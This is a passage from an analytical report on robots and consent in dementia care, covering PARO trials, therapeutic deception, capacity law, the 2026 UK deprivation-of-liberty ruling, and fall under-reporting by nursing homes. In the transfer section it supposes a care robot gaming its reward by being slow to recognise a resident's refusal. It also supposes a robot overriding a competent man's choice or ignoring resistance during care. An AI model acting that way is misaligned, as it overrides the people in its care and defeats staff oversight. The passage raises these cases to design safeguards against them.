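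There is good evidence for the first premise. A 2011 trial by Husebo and colleagues in the *BMJ* studied 352 Norwegian nursing-home residents who had dementia and disturbed behaviour. In half of the units, doctors treated everyone for pain according to a fixed plan, mostly with paracetamol. After eight weeks, agitation in those units was 17% lower than in the others. Some residents received opioids, which can sedate, so pain relief may not explain the whole difference. But it is hard to see how paracetamol could have helped unless many of these residents had untreated pain.

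Calm can still be a good goal. Suppose Mrs A sees strange men in her room every night and screams. Staff have treated her for infection, checked her medicines, left a light on and sat with her, and she is still terrified. Her fear is informative, but the only need left for staff to meet is her need to be less afraid. Refusing her a drug because agitation might be a message would leave her suffering. Calming her is also right if she panics while being lifted, because the search for a cause has to wait until she is safe.

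If Mrs A cries in grief on the anniversary of her husband's death, however, a carer has nothing to correct. She may want company or a photograph, or to be left alone. A robot that treated her crying as a symptom would try to cheer her up.

It is hard to decide how long staff should look for a cause before they treat the distress itself, and CMS sets no time limit. A long search is unkind to a resident who is frightened now, but staff who stop early tend to settle on whichever cause is easiest to find. It makes sense for a robot to comfort the resident immediately while it calls someone who can look for the cause, and to get no credit for the resident's calm until that person has come.

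### Whether a robot can replace a sedative

A robot can't legally be a chemical restraint, because it isn't a drug. Staff are more likely to record it as one of the alternatives they must try before a drug. This gives a home that wants to sedate Mrs A an incentive to hand her a robot seal for ten minutes, note that it didn't help and use that note to ask the doctor for a sedative. CMS guards against this to some extent. It asks for several approaches and defines them as individual care aimed at "understanding, preventing, relieving, and/or accommodating" distress, and ten minutes with a seal does little to help staff understand her distress.

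A robot has advantages over a sedative. It doesn't cause strokes, and Mrs A stays awake, so she can still complain. But it can distract her from a pain that somebody ought to treat. Most trials of whether robots calm people have used PARO, the robot seal from Wright's study. PARO moves its head and flippers, blinks and cries when someone pets it or talks to it.

Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, ran the most informative trial, with 415 residents with dementia in 28 Australian homes. They randomly assigned nine homes to PARO, ten to a PARO with its robotic features switched off, and nine to usual care. Three afternoons a week for ten weeks, an assistant gave each resident in the first two groups the seal and left them with it for 15 minutes. Earlier studies usually kept a person in the room, so nobody could tell whether the robot or the company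 had helped. Coders who did not know the other groups' treatment scored videos of the residents, and staff rated agitation over the previous fortnight on a 14-item scale.

The table gives the size of each clear difference after ten weeks, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Outcome | PARO against usual care | PARO against the switched-off seal |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | Not applicable | 0.61 |
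| Talking to or about the seal | Not applicable | 0.29 |
| Pleasure | 0.20 | No clear difference |
| Agitation on video | 0.12 | No clear difference |
| Agitation rated by staff | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The robot held people's attention better than the toy did, but was no better at calming them. Even compared with usual care, it reduced agitation only very slightly, and the effect was gone five weeks after the sessions ended. The trial's design may partly explain these results. Moyle and colleagues did not select residents for being agitated, so many had little agitation to reduce, and many staff did not fill in the rating scale. The sessions were also short, at fifteen minutes each.

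Anger rose slightly in the PARO group in the first and fifth weeks compared with usual care. The videos showed that a few residents were angry because the seal had interrupted them, because other residents kept handling it, or because the assistant took it away. These reasons are all understandable, and an anger score alone would not distinguish residents who did not want the robot from those who wanted it back.

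Two reviews that pool several trials estimate almost the same reduction in agitation from robots, but only one has a confidence interval that excludes no effect. Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Robot Interventions for People With Dementia*, found a reduction of 0.36 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.56. Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, found a reduction of 0.32, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.71. Each estimate rests on four studies, and most of the difference between the intervals comes from the statistical method. Kim and Jeon used a correction for small numbers of trials, which here multiplies the standard error by about 3.2 instead of the usual 2. This is the safer choice with so few trials. They also calculate that the effect in a new setting could range from a slight worsening to a large improvement,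 and they rate the certainty of the evidence on agitation as very low.

A newer Japanese trial found clearer signs of benefit for staff than for residents. Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026), in *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*, placed PARO in the day rooms of six group homes for an hour, either once or three times a week, and asked staff to stay out of the interaction. After a month, the scores for how burdensome staff found residents' symptoms had improved by 3.3 points more in the homes with three sessions than in those with one, on a scale of 0 to 60. The symptoms themselves improved by 2 points more on a scale of 0 to 36, a difference that could have been due to chance. The trial is weak evidence for either result because it had no group without PARO, the pandemic stopped it at 85 of a planned 147 residents, and residents in the homes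 with three sessions had milder symptoms from the start. One author works at the institute that developed PARO.

Less strain on staff is good, and a rested carer may be kinder. But if a home judged PARO by staff burden, it could call the robot a success without knowing whether any resident felt better.

The evidence on drug use is thinner. Inoue and colleagues report that PARO reduced the need for both psychotropic drugs and painkillers in Petersen and colleagues' American trial of 61 residents. Kim and Jeon found the direction of change unclear in some of that trial's published scores. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* reports that people with severe dementia used less psychotropic medication in a nursing home where trained nurses led group sessions with PARO. Neither of the pooled reviews combined results on drugs. The fall in painkiller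 use is also hard to interpret. Pleasant company can ease pain, but a resident absorbed in PARO may complain less while hurting just as much, and staff who give painkillers in response to complaints would then give that resident fewer.

The same review describes an analysis in which people who were less agitated at the start gained more from PARO. The researchers who ran it advised using PARO only for low or moderate agitation. Residents agitated enough to justify an antipsychotic are therefore among the least likely to be calmed by a robot. PARO may still help keep milder distress from getting worse, but no trial here shows that it can replace a sedative. Moyle and colleagues suggest that a soft toy may be enough when money is short, and that PARO should be used while staff are busy elsewhere, without replacing the time they spend with residents.

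### Is a robot seal a deception?

Robert and Linda Sparrow, who feared that homes would use robots to cut human contact, also object that robot companions work by deceiving people. Their case, which builds on Robert Sparrow's earlier essay on robot dogs, comes down to four premises:

1. A robot companion comforts someone largely because she believes, at some level, that it is alive or cares about her.
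2. That belief is false.
3. Comfort that rests on such a belief is not a real benefit, because people want to be loved, and not merely to feel loved.
4. It is wrong to design or hand out a machine in order to produce the belief.

Nobody in the dispute denies the second premise, but the first is an empirical claim, and it is doubtful. People cry at films without believing them, and the philosopher Raffaele Rodogno has suggested that owners of robot pets may be doing something similar. If Mrs A strokes the seal, laughs and says "silly thing, you need new batteries", she has been comforted without a false belief, and the Sparrows' objection doesn't apply to her. The Australian trial gives this defence some support, since a seal that did nothing soothed people about as well as one that responded. But the inactive seal looked just like PARO, and some residents may have taken it for a live animal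 too. The defence is weakest for people with advanced dementia, who may no longer be able to tell pretence from reality.

The third premise is plausible for someone choosing how to live, since few people would swap their friends for convincing imitations. It is less plausible as a reason to take a robot seal away from a woman who is dying, frightened and happy to hold it. She may have an interest in knowing the truth, but that must be weighed against her interest in not being afraid, and the Sparrows give the truth more weight than many people in her position would.

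Amanda Sharkey and the roboticist Noel Sharkey change the fourth premise. In *Granny and the Robots* (2012) they list deception and infantilisation among the risks of robot care. In *We Need to Talk About Deception in Social Robotics!* (2021) they argue that a robot can deceive without anyone intending it to, and that the deception is wrong when it harms individuals or society. They judge deception by its effect on the person rather than the designer's intentions, much as CMS judges restraint, so a designer can look for specific harms. If Mrs A tells the seal that her hip hurts and believes that she has told somebody, she goes without a painkiller because of that false belief. She could also miss a meal by saving her lunch for the seal. If she only thinks that it likes her, the harm is much harder to find.

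Human carers face the same problem when Mrs A asks where her husband is. Telling her that he died may renew her grief each time, so carers often say that he is at work. This is known as *therapeutic lying*. In a British survey that James and colleagues published in 2006, nearly all the care staff who answered said they sometimes lied to residents with dementia. Day and colleagues later interviewed people with dementia, who tended to accept lies told in a person's best interests but worried about what would happen if that person found out.

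A carer can often avoid both lying and telling a painful truth. CMS describes a resident with dementia who tries to leave the building to meet her children at the school bus. It suggests walking with her without disputing her plan, and asking her to talk about her children. The carer says nothing false and responds to what she may be missing. This also leaves her free to say more, and the carer may learn why she is anxious at three o'clock every day. Critics could still call this approach deception by omission.

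The parallel justifies less for robots than it seems to, because a carer who lies has usually tried to judge what this person can bear today, and can stop if the lie upsets her. A talking robot that greets everyone with "I missed you" tells them the same lie whether they would enjoy it, be insulted or believe it. A designer can avoid most of this problem by keeping false claims out of the robot's speech and having it answer truthfully if someone asks whether it is alive. Staff should follow the same rule. In Inoue's trial, staff did not claim that PARO was an animal when they announced "PARO is here" and invited people to play with it.

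### Telling comfort from pacification

Deception is therefore a poor guide to when calming someone is wrong. A sedative involves no pretence, and a robot seal can keep Mrs A quiet while her hip goes untreated even if she knows the seal is a machine. Three other questions are better guides.

A robot seal in Mrs A's lap is a comfort if a nurse has already checked her for pain, infection, thirst and the other causes on CMS's list. If staff brought the seal out because she was noisy, nobody can yet tell whether it is a comfort. The answer should come from a note of what someone checked and found, because she could be calm afterwards even if nobody had looked for the cause.

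*Did human contact fall?* Loneliness is one of the listed causes, and a robot that eases it while staff and visitors stay away may be making the loneliness worse. A home would need to record how much time people spend with the resident before and after the robot arrives. Inoue and colleagues measured two outcomes, symptoms and burden, and neither could have shown a drop in human contact.

*Can she end it?* Mrs A should be able to end the session by pushing the seal away or putting it down. A robot that whimpered when she let go would make stopping harder, and so would a carer who kept handing it back. The Australian videos show that people may also mind when someone else ends the session.

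A sedative does worst on the last question, because the resident can't take back a tablet once she has swallowed it. When a drug is still justified, as it is for her hallucinations of men in her room, other people have to be ready to stop it for her. The 14-day limit, the in-person examination and the repeated attempts to lower the dose exist for this purpose.

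## Consent, refusal and capacity

Mrs A can end a session with a robot seal by putting it down. Stopping a wash or a lift is harder, because whoever is doing it has to notice that she wants to stop and accept that her wish counts. The legal weight of her wish depends on what she understands, what she is refusing and which country she lives in.

### What counts as a yes or a no

A person gives *informed consent* when they freely agree to something specific, understand what it involves, its risks and the alternatives, and are legally able to decide. This legal ability is called *capacity*, and it is judged for a particular decision at a particular time. Mrs A may be able to decide about a bath at ten in the morning but not at nine at night, and may never be able to decide whether to sell her house. A *representative* has legal authority to decide for her, such as a daughter who holds a power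 of attorney for health care.

People without capacity can still agree to things or refuse them. *Assent* is agreement from someone who can't legally consent. For example, Mrs A assents if she holds out her arm when a carer asks, "Shall we get you washed?" *Dissent* is refusal by words, gesture or resistance, whether or not the person has capacity. Assent doesn't replace consent, so the carer still needs another legal basis for the wash. Lying still doesn't count as assent, because Mrs A may be content, frightened or sedated.

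### American rights to refuse

The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) gives nursing-home residents the right to "request, refuse, and/or discontinue treatment". CMS's guidance on the right to information, in the *State Operations Manual* (2017), counts nursing care as treatment, so refusing help with a wash can matter as much as refusing an operation. A practitioner must explain the risks, benefits and alternatives so that the resident can choose. The home must also tell her in advance what care she will get and what type of caregiver will provide it. The drafters were presumably thinking of nurses and therapists, but a resident who expects an aide and gets a lifting robot has not had the notice this rule is meant to give.

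The right to refuse treatment doesn't entitle residents to insist on medically unnecessary treatment, including a lap belt they don't need. This distinction is reasonable because a resident who refuses treatment asks others to leave her body alone, while one who demands a restraint asks them to do something harmful to it, and they remain responsible for the harm.

A resident's refusal doesn't end the home's duties. Under CMS's guidance in the *State Operations Manual* (2023), staff must still try to prevent pressure sores in a dying resident who has refused food and fluids. They should also look for the reason behind a refusal, because a resident who can't explain herself may be in pain or afraid of a particular member of staff. If Mrs A refuses a lifting robot, the home has to offer her another way to get out of bed, usually with a carer's help.

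Her daughter's authority has limits too. If no court has found a resident incompetent, she can choose her own representative and keeps every right she has not handed over. Even if a court has found her incompetent, she must have the chance to take part in planning her care. If the home wants to test an experimental robot treatment as research, Mrs A, or her representative if she lacks capacity, must be able to refuse before or during the study. Signing the admission forms can't settle all this in advance.

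### England's Mental Capacity Act

American rules leave the definition of capacity to the states. England and Wales have a single statute, the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which begins with five principles:

1. A person has capacity unless someone establishes that she lacks it.
2. Nobody may treat her as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help her have failed.
3. An unwise decision does not by itself show that she lacks capacity.
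4. Anyone who acts for a person without capacity must act in her best interests.
5. Before acting, they must consider whether something less restrictive of her rights and freedom would work as well.

A person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain makes her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate her choice. Retaining the information briefly can be enough, so Mrs A may validly agree to a wash that she will have forgotten by lunchtime.

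Her neighbour with the broken hip has a clear mind and wants to walk to the bathroom without a robot's arm around him. He can explain that he might fall and that he prefers the risk. Staff may warn him, but the decision is his. If a robot blocks his way because it calculates a 12% chance of a fall, it treats an unwise decision as incapacity.

"Best interests" covers more than health. The Act requires carers to consider a person's past and present wishes, her feelings, beliefs and values, and what the people close to her think. In 2015 a hospital asked the Court of Protection whether surgeons could amputate the badly infected leg of Mr B, a 73-year-old man who was likely to die without the operation. He had a severe mental illness and lacked capacity to decide, but he consistently refused. The judge visited him in hospital and ruled that forcing the operation on him would not be in his best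 interests. Under English law, then, a refusal by someone who lacks capacity carries weight but isn't binding.

A carer who washes Mrs A has legal protection if the carer takes reasonable steps to find out whether Mrs A can decide about the wash, and reasonably believes that Mrs A can't and that the wash is in her best interests. The carer may have to defend that belief later. An entry in a robot's database reading "lacks capacity: yes" doesn't meet this standard, because it doesn't specify which decision was assessed or when. It would be unkind and legally wrong for a robot to discount everything Mrs A refuses because of that entry.

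### Deprivation of liberty and the 2026 ruling

A care home can deprive Mrs A of her liberty without touching her, for instance by locking the doors and watching her all day. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights then requires a lawful procedure and access to a court. In care homes in England and Wales, that procedure is the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards. The home applies to the local authority, which sends outside assessors and appoints someone to represent the resident.

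In *Cheshire West* (2014), the UK Supreme Court adopted an "acid test" for people who lack capacity to decide where they live. A person was deprived of her liberty if she was under continuous supervision and control and was not free to leave, even if she was happy there. Lady Hale, who gave the leading judgment, wrote that "a gilded cage is still a cage", and she thought that people who don't complain especially need someone independent to check on them.

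Applications in England rose from under 14,000 in the year before the judgment to over 300,000 a year, and local authorities fell far behind in processing them. 39 Essex Chambers' *Three members of chambers appear in a landmark Supreme Court decision* (2026) puts the number of people considered deprived of their liberty in care settings in England and Wales at about 400,000.

In *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland*, decided on 2 June 2026, seven justices of the UK Supreme Court unanimously overruled *Cheshire West*. According to the press summary, courts must now look at the person's whole situation, including the type, duration and effects of the restrictions and how staff apply them. The purpose of the restrictions, how normal the setting is and whether the person objects can all matter, but no single factor decides the case. Someone without legal capacity can also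 give "valid consent" to confinement if she is aware enough of her living arrangements to know and communicate whether she is happy with them. This consent is closer to assent than to informed consent, but it now has legal effect.

Suppose Mrs A lives behind a door with a keypad and staff always know where she is. Under the acid test, she would have been deprived of her liberty. Under the new test, she probably isn't if she says she likes the place and never tries the door, but she probably is if she stands there every afternoon asking to go home.

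The court recognised that such wishes can be hard to interpret. Its judgment, quoted in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West*, forbids inferring valid consent where there is serious doubt. The Department of Health and Social Care's first guidance on the ruling, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (15 June 2026), lists pushing staff away during care as a possible objection. It also warns that compliance is not automatically consent, and that sedation, fear or a wish not to be a burden can hide what someone feels. A robot that finishes a wash despite being pushed away and records only "wash completed" therefore loses evidence relevant to whether Mrs A is being deprived of her liberty.

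Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* reported that three charities that took part in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation". Their concern is reasonable, because residents who cause the least trouble are now the most likely to lose their outside assessors. But the old test took up assessors' time on people who were plainly content, while others waited. The ruling's effect depends largely on how hard homes look for objections, and homes have less paperwork if they find none.

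*Experiencing the ‘necessary element’ of coercion* (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, 2026) describes a care-home resident, TW, who repeatedly objected to living there, but mainly to outsiders rather than to the carers she saw every day. The council's experienced assessor, who had not been able to engage with her, concluded that she was not deprived of her liberty. After hearing more from TW's social worker, the council took a neutral position in court. A robot that recorded TW's behaviour only during daily care might have missed her objections and reported that she was content.

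The judge in that case described a spectrum from a young person happy in a foster placement to a teenager strongly objecting to a secure unit. People whose objections come and go fall in between. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Post-AGNI case tracker* (2026) reports that most rulings since June depend on their own facts and set no precedent. The new test is probably fairer to contented people, but a programmer could not write it as two yes-or-no questions, as was possible with the acid test.

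Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Article 8 protections after AGNI* (2026) describes how courts are also working out what people outside the safeguards can still claim under Article 8, the right to private and family life. Parliament passed a replacement for the safeguards, the Liberty Protection Safeguards, in 2019. Care Inspectorate Wales' *Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards* (2026) notes that the replacement should have been in place by 2022. The government announced a consultation on it in October 2025 and planned to open the consultation in the first half of 2026. After the June guidance, BIHR's *The Supreme Court redefines how the right to liberty applies* still listed the consultation only as expected in 2026.

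### Supporting decisions instead of replacing them

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities offers a more radical approach. It recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else, and requires states to give them the support they need to use it. The United Kingdom has ratified the convention, while the United States has only signed it. In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention drew three conclusions:

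1. A person's difficulty in making decisions never justifies denying her legal capacity.
2. States must therefore replace systems in which others decide for her with systems that support her own decisions.
3. If nobody can find out what she wants after serious effort, others should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences, not on her best interests.

Someone who knows Mrs A might support her by showing her the flannel and the shower hose, watching which one she reaches for, and telling the carer that she has always washed at the sink. Support like this could settle many disputes that look like questions of capacity, and the English Act's second principle already requires something similar.

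Critics reply that if Mrs A can no longer express any view, the person interpreting her will is in practice deciding for her. That is true, but the interpreter must ask what she would want, not what would be good for her, and the answers can differ. The psychiatrist George Szmukler has raised a harder problem. A person's will, meaning her settled values, can conflict with her present preferences. Mrs A may have been fastidious all her life and now fight every wash. A carer who is told to respect her "will and preferences" still doesn't know which to follow. Supporters can also steer people, especially if the supporter is an exhausted daughter who needs the wash to be over.

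Ireland's Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015, in force since 2023, is a compromise. It drops the best-interests standard and requires people to give effect to someone's past and present will and preferences as far as practicable. But it keeps a test of capacity and lets a court appoint a representative when support with decisions isn't enough.

The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling, like Article 12, gives legal effect to the wishes of people without capacity, but the effect is different. Under the ruling, a contented resident may lose an outside check on her care, and a resident who objects gains a procedure but not the right to leave.

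### When Mrs A fights the wash

The most common problem carers face is that a person with dementia resists washing. Training usually teaches carers to stop, make sure the person is warm and safe, look for the cause, and come back later or send someone else. They can also offer a smaller wash, such as only the face and hands.

Sloane and colleagues, who also produced *Bathing Without a Battle*, tested a gentler approach in a randomised trial published in 2004. The trial included 73 residents of 15 American nursing homes who became agitated during bathing. Some had showers that carers adapted to their preferences. Others had a towel bath, in which the carer washes the person in bed through warm, damp towels. Aggressive incidents fell by 53% with the adapted showers and 60% with the towel bath, with no significant fall under usual care. The showers took about three minutes longer than before,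 while the towel baths took no extra time. The benefit seems to go beyond reduced aggression, since residents also showed less discomfort, their skin improved and carers washed as much of the body as before.

Tone of voice may also affect whether residents resist care. In 2009 the nursing researcher Kristine Williams and colleagues analysed videos of 20 residents with dementia during care. The probability of resistance was 0.55 when staff used baby talk ("Are we ready for our bath, sweetie?") and 0.26 when they talked normally. Staff may have used baby talk because a resident was already upset, so it may not explain the whole difference. Still, a designer can leave baby talk out of a robot's speech without any drawback.

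A robot that keeps coming back later to ask again may get a yes by chance, a problem that training for human carers rarely needs to cover. Suppose Mrs A has a 20% chance of saying yes to each request, whatever she wants, and that the chances are independent. After eight requests, the chance of at least one yes is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. A busy carer won't ask eight times in a morning, but a robot can, and it would record that yes as consent. The home should therefore limit the number of requests, and something that might have caused the refusal, such as the time, the temperature or the person asking, should be different each time.

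Mrs A's refusal begins to conflict with the duty not to neglect her when staying unwashed starts to cause harm. Missing one wash on the morning sheet usually doesn't reach that point, since most people can go several days without a full wash if someone keeps the vulnerable skin clean. Urine on sore skin is more urgent. In that case, a nurse should check Mrs A, treat any pain before the next attempt and have the carer wash only the area at risk.

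If Mrs A still fights the wash, whether a carer may hold her depends on the rules for physical restraint, and a person has to make that decision each time. A robot can report that she has refused three times and that her skin looks red, but it shouldn't carry out a forced wash, because whoever does so must keep judging whether the force is still justified.

### "No" in mid-air

Suppose Mrs A agrees to let a robot move her from her bed to her wheelchair, but says "no" halfway through. The robot would leave her hanging between the two if it froze, drop her if it let go, and ignore her refusal if it carried on.

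In *Ciarlariello v. Schacter* (1993), the Supreme Court of Canada held that doctors must stop a procedure when a patient withdraws consent, unless stopping would threaten the patient's life or cause immediate and serious harm to their health. The patient in that case had told doctors to stop during a scan of the blood vessels in her brain. They stopped, and she then agreed to go on. England's Mental Capacity Act has a comparable rule for research on people who lack capacity. Researchers must withdraw participants without delay if they show in any way that they want to leave, but may continue a treatment if ending it would put the participant's health at significant risk.

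If Mrs A says "no" during a transfer, the robot should give up its goal and take her to the nearest safe position, as it should when she struggles during a lift. But if "nearest" means quickest to reach, the robot may complete the transfer she has refused. Suppose the transfer to the chair takes 40 seconds at a steady speed and the robot can reverse. After 20 seconds, going on is quicker than going back, so the robot would put her in the chair whenever it recognised a "no" after that point. If it needed five seconds to recognise the word, that would include any "no" she said after 15 seconds. A robot rewarded for reaching the chair could therefore gain by being slow to recognise a refusal.

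The designer can have the robot return the resident to the bed by default after a "no" and continue to the chair only if that saves more than, say, ten seconds in the air. Returning takes *t* seconds and continuing takes 40 − *t*, so the robot continues only if *t* − (40 − *t*) > 10, that is, if the "no" comes more than 25 seconds into the transfer. The robot should earn no more reward for reaching the chair after a "no" than for returning to the bed, and it should record reaching the chair as an interrupted transfer.

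To follow this rule, the robot must detect several things:

- *Her refusal*, in whatever form it takes. She may say "no" in her first language, stiffen, or grab at the bed. After a stroke she may say "yes" while shaking her head.
- *Her support*, meaning how securely it is holding her and whether she is slipping or in pain.
- *Its way out*, including whether the bed is clear, the wheelchair's brakes are on and it has enough power for either route.

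The robot must always be able to reach a position in which the bed, the chair or, as a last resort, the floor carries Mrs A's weight. Before every movement, its program should check that a safe route to such a position will still exist afterwards, even if the main power fails. Control engineers call a similar property *recursive feasibility*, which means that a safe plan now guarantees a safe plan at the next step. This has to be a constraint, so a robot that can lift Mrs A but can't put her back must not start the lift. Replaying a recorded movement, as AIREC did with its dummy, would be acceptable only if the robot also had a tested way back from every point in the recording.

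Sometimes it won't be clear whether she wants to stop, since "oh no" may refer to a dropped slipper. Let *p* be the probability that she wants to stop, *D* the harm of going back needlessly and *R* the harm of ignoring a real refusal. Going back is better when *pR* > (1 − *p*)*D*, or *p* > *D*/(*D* + *R*). If ignoring a real refusal is nine times as bad as going back needlessly, the robot should go back whenever *p* exceeds 10%. Weighing harms is legitimate here because her meaning is unclear. The robot must not use the same calculation to decide whether to obey a clear refusal. A threshold this low will cause false alarms, so staff need to review them to make sure she isn't regularly left in bed all morning.

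The robot should pause and ask the resident again when its arms have taken some of her weight but the mattress still carries the rest. This is the last moment when it can stop at once, so asking then will lead to fewer refusals in mid-air. Before the lift, it should also tell her that putting her down from higher up takes a few seconds.

Once Mrs A is safe, the robot should call a carer and report what she said or did, without trying to persuade her or deciding what happens next. The carer can ask what was wrong and may find that the robot's arm was pressing on her bad hip. If Mrs A is able to decide about the transfer, the decision is hers. If she isn't, in England someone else decides in her best interests, and in the United States her representative decides within the limits of state law. Whoever decides for her should treat her "no" as evidence about the lift, and it should be tried again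 only if there is a new reason to think she will accept it.

### Agreeing to touch and to cameras

A person who agrees to use a robot may accept only some kinds of touch from it. Mrs A may be happy for a robot to steady her elbow but not to wash between her legs. She needs to know where it will touch her, how firmly, what she will have to do, how she can stop it and who will help her if she declines. *Reconceptualizing Autonomy in Elderly Care in the Robot Era* (Li, 2022) reports a Suzhou caregiver's account of a toileting robot that made people lie still in a fixed position and rubbed their skin. Staff eventually went back to doing the job themselves. Someone who had agreed to "help from a toileting robot" would not have known that it involved lying still or having her skin rubbed.

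A person with dementia will often understand a demonstration better than a form. A carer can let the robot hold the carer's own arm first, then invite Mrs A to touch the padding and try the stop button. If she won't remember the demonstration tomorrow, somebody has to introduce the robot again, and her willingness today only suggests that she may agree again.

Mrs A can push away an arm, but consent to a camera is harder because she can't feel it and may not know it is recording her. The camera also records her roommate, visitors and carers. Minnesota's law on cameras that residents or families put in nursing-home rooms, in force since 2020, is a useful model, although it was not written for robots. A representative can consent for a resident who can't understand the monitoring, but not if the resident objects after someone has explained it to her. Roommates must consent too, and a resident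 can set conditions, such as switching the camera off while she dresses or bathes.

A lifting robot may be unable to work safely with its camera off, so a resident who refuses the camera would also have to refuse the lift. Designers can reduce what she has to accept by separating the camera's uses. The robot may need an image for a fraction of a second to find her shoulder, but it doesn't need to store the image, send it to her daughter or let the manufacturer use it to train another robot. The home should ask for her consent to each of those additional uses separately, and she should still be able to use the robot if she refuses any of them.

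## Inspections, quality measures and false reporting

A camera might show whether Mrs A's carer stopped when she said no, but most residents have no camera, and many would refuse one. Without one, people outside the room can find out only by watching another wash, asking her, or reading what the carer wrote. American surveyors do all three when they visit. Between visits, CMS scores each home largely on information the home supplies about itself. Auditors have compared some of this information with hospital and pharmacy bills and found serious errors.

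### How surveyors inspect a home

Inspections are unannounced, and CMS's *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Chapter 7* (2026) includes rules on varying the time of day, day of the week and time of the month so that homes can't predict them. Homes with a poor record may get more frequent visits, according to the Long Term Care Community Coalition's *A Guide to Nursing Home Oversight & Enforcement* (2021), an advocacy group's handbook. The guide also quotes CMS's advice to include social workers, dietitians, pharmacists and other specialists on the inspection team when possible, because the rules cover much more than nursing.

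Under the procedure that CMS introduced in 2017, surveyors first talk to many residents, observe them and their surroundings, and skim their records. They then choose a smaller sample to investigate closely. If Mrs A is in that sample, a surveyor might ask to stay for her morning wash, and note whether the carer closes the door, explains what she is doing and stops when Mrs A pulls away. The surveyor might later ask Mrs A how her mornings usually go, telephone her daughter, ask the carer what she does when Mrs A refuses, and then read the care plan and daily notes. If the daily notes record "no resistance" every day for a month, but Mrs A fought the only wash the surveyor saw, the surveyor has good reason to distrust the notes.

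Surveyors don't always mention a problem as soon as they see it. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers, reports that CMS tells surveyors to consider first whether to keep watching until they can establish a trend. This is sensible because a carer who knows that the surveyor is watching how carers wash residents will wash them more carefully for the rest of the week.

The home still has some influence over what surveyors find. It can bring in extra staff once they arrive, and it writes the records they read. It also affects which residents they investigate, because CMS's software uses the home's own assessments to preselect about 70% of the sample.

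Surveyors give each deficiency a letter for its severity and its scope, or how many residents it affects:

| Severity | Isolated | Pattern | Widespread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate jeopardy | J | K | L |
| Actual harm | G | H | I |
| No actual harm, but potential for more than minimal harm | D | E | F |
| Potential for minimal harm | A | B | C |

Immediate jeopardy means the breach has caused, or is likely to cause, serious injury, harm, impairment or death. If carers have held down only Mrs A, and she seems unharmed, the grade is D. If they have done the same to several residents, it is E. If Mrs A now screams whenever someone brings a flannel, the surveyor can find that holding her down harmed her, which raises the grade to G.

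### Quality measures and star ratings

CMS calculates most quality measures from the Minimum Data Set, a standard assessment of each resident. CMS's *Quality Measures* lists, among others, the percentage of long-stay residents who had a fall with major injury, received an antipsychotic, were physically restrained, or became less able to walk independently. These measures cover nearly every resident all year, whereas surveyors look closely at a few residents about once a year. But the home's own staff complete the assessments used to evaluate it.

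Families can see the results on a public website, Care Compare, which gives each home one to five stars overall and separate stars for inspections, staffing and quality measures. CMS's *Five-Star Quality Rating System* describes a five-star home as "much above average", but also advises families to visit homes and ask local advocates. A nearby home with fewer stars may be the better choice if relatives would come more often.

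A home has to keep improving its figures to keep its stars. LeadingAge explains that every six months, CMS raises the thresholds for the quality-measure rating by half of the previous improvement. For antipsychotics, CMS also sets the scoring thresholds to divide homes into ten equal groups, according to its *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025). An honest home can therefore fall into a lower group because other homes have understated their antipsychotic use.

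### Falls that homes did not report

The falls measure did badly when HHS OIG, the inspector general's office of the US health department, checked it against hospital bills. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) describes the method:

1. The auditors searched a year of Medicare hospital claims, from July 2022 to June 2023, for people admitted after a fall with a major injury, such as a fracture or bleeding around the brain.
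2. They matched each admission to the assessment that a nursing home must complete when a resident goes to hospital.
3. They checked whether that assessment recorded a fall with major injury.

Homes did not report 18,369 of 42,236 such falls, or 43%. Homes whose published rate for long-stay residents was 2% or lower left out almost two-thirds, while those that published 5% or more left out about one-third. One large home in New York with five stars reported only 3 of its 13 falls, and its published rate was 1.3%, against a national average of 3.4%.

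A home's published rate of serious falls is roughly the true rate multiplied by the share of falls it reports. If 6% of residents in one home have a serious fall and the home reports a quarter of them, it publishes a rate of 1.5%. If 3% of residents in a second home have a serious fall and the home reports every fall, it publishes 3%. If Mrs A's daughter chose between them using the rates published online, she would pick the first home, where residents are twice as likely to have a serious fall.

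HHS OIG concludes that low published fall rates probably reflect missing reports more than safe homes. This is a fair warning to families, but it doesn't show that homes hid falls on purpose, and the auditors did not investigate why falls went unreported. Leaving out falls lowers a home's rate, so homes with low rates would include many poor reporters even if every omission were an honest mistake.

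Some of the figures suggest carelessness. Homes failed to report 54% of short-stay residents' falls but only 27% of long-stay residents' falls. A home protecting its rating would have omitted more of the long-stay falls, because only the long-stay measure counts towards the stars. Staff may also send someone to hospital with a sore hip and never learn that it was broken, though CMS expects them to correct the assessment if they find out. The share of unreported falls ranged from 21% in South Dakota to 64% in Washington, DC, which suggests that training or local inspection practice matters.

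HHS OIG's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* found a similar problem in care in people's own homes two years earlier. CMS now plans to add hospital claims to the falls measure. It published the technical specification in November 2025 but has not set a date for publishing results. HHS OIG still lists both of its recommendations as unimplemented.

### False diagnoses of schizophrenia

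CMS began publishing each home's use of antipsychotics in 2012 and has counted it towards the home's star rating since 2015. The measure excludes residents with schizophrenia, Tourette's syndrome or Huntington's disease, who may have good reason to take these drugs. Without that exemption, a home that specialised in serious mental illness would lose stars for treating it. But until 2026 CMS relied on the home's own report of the diagnosis.

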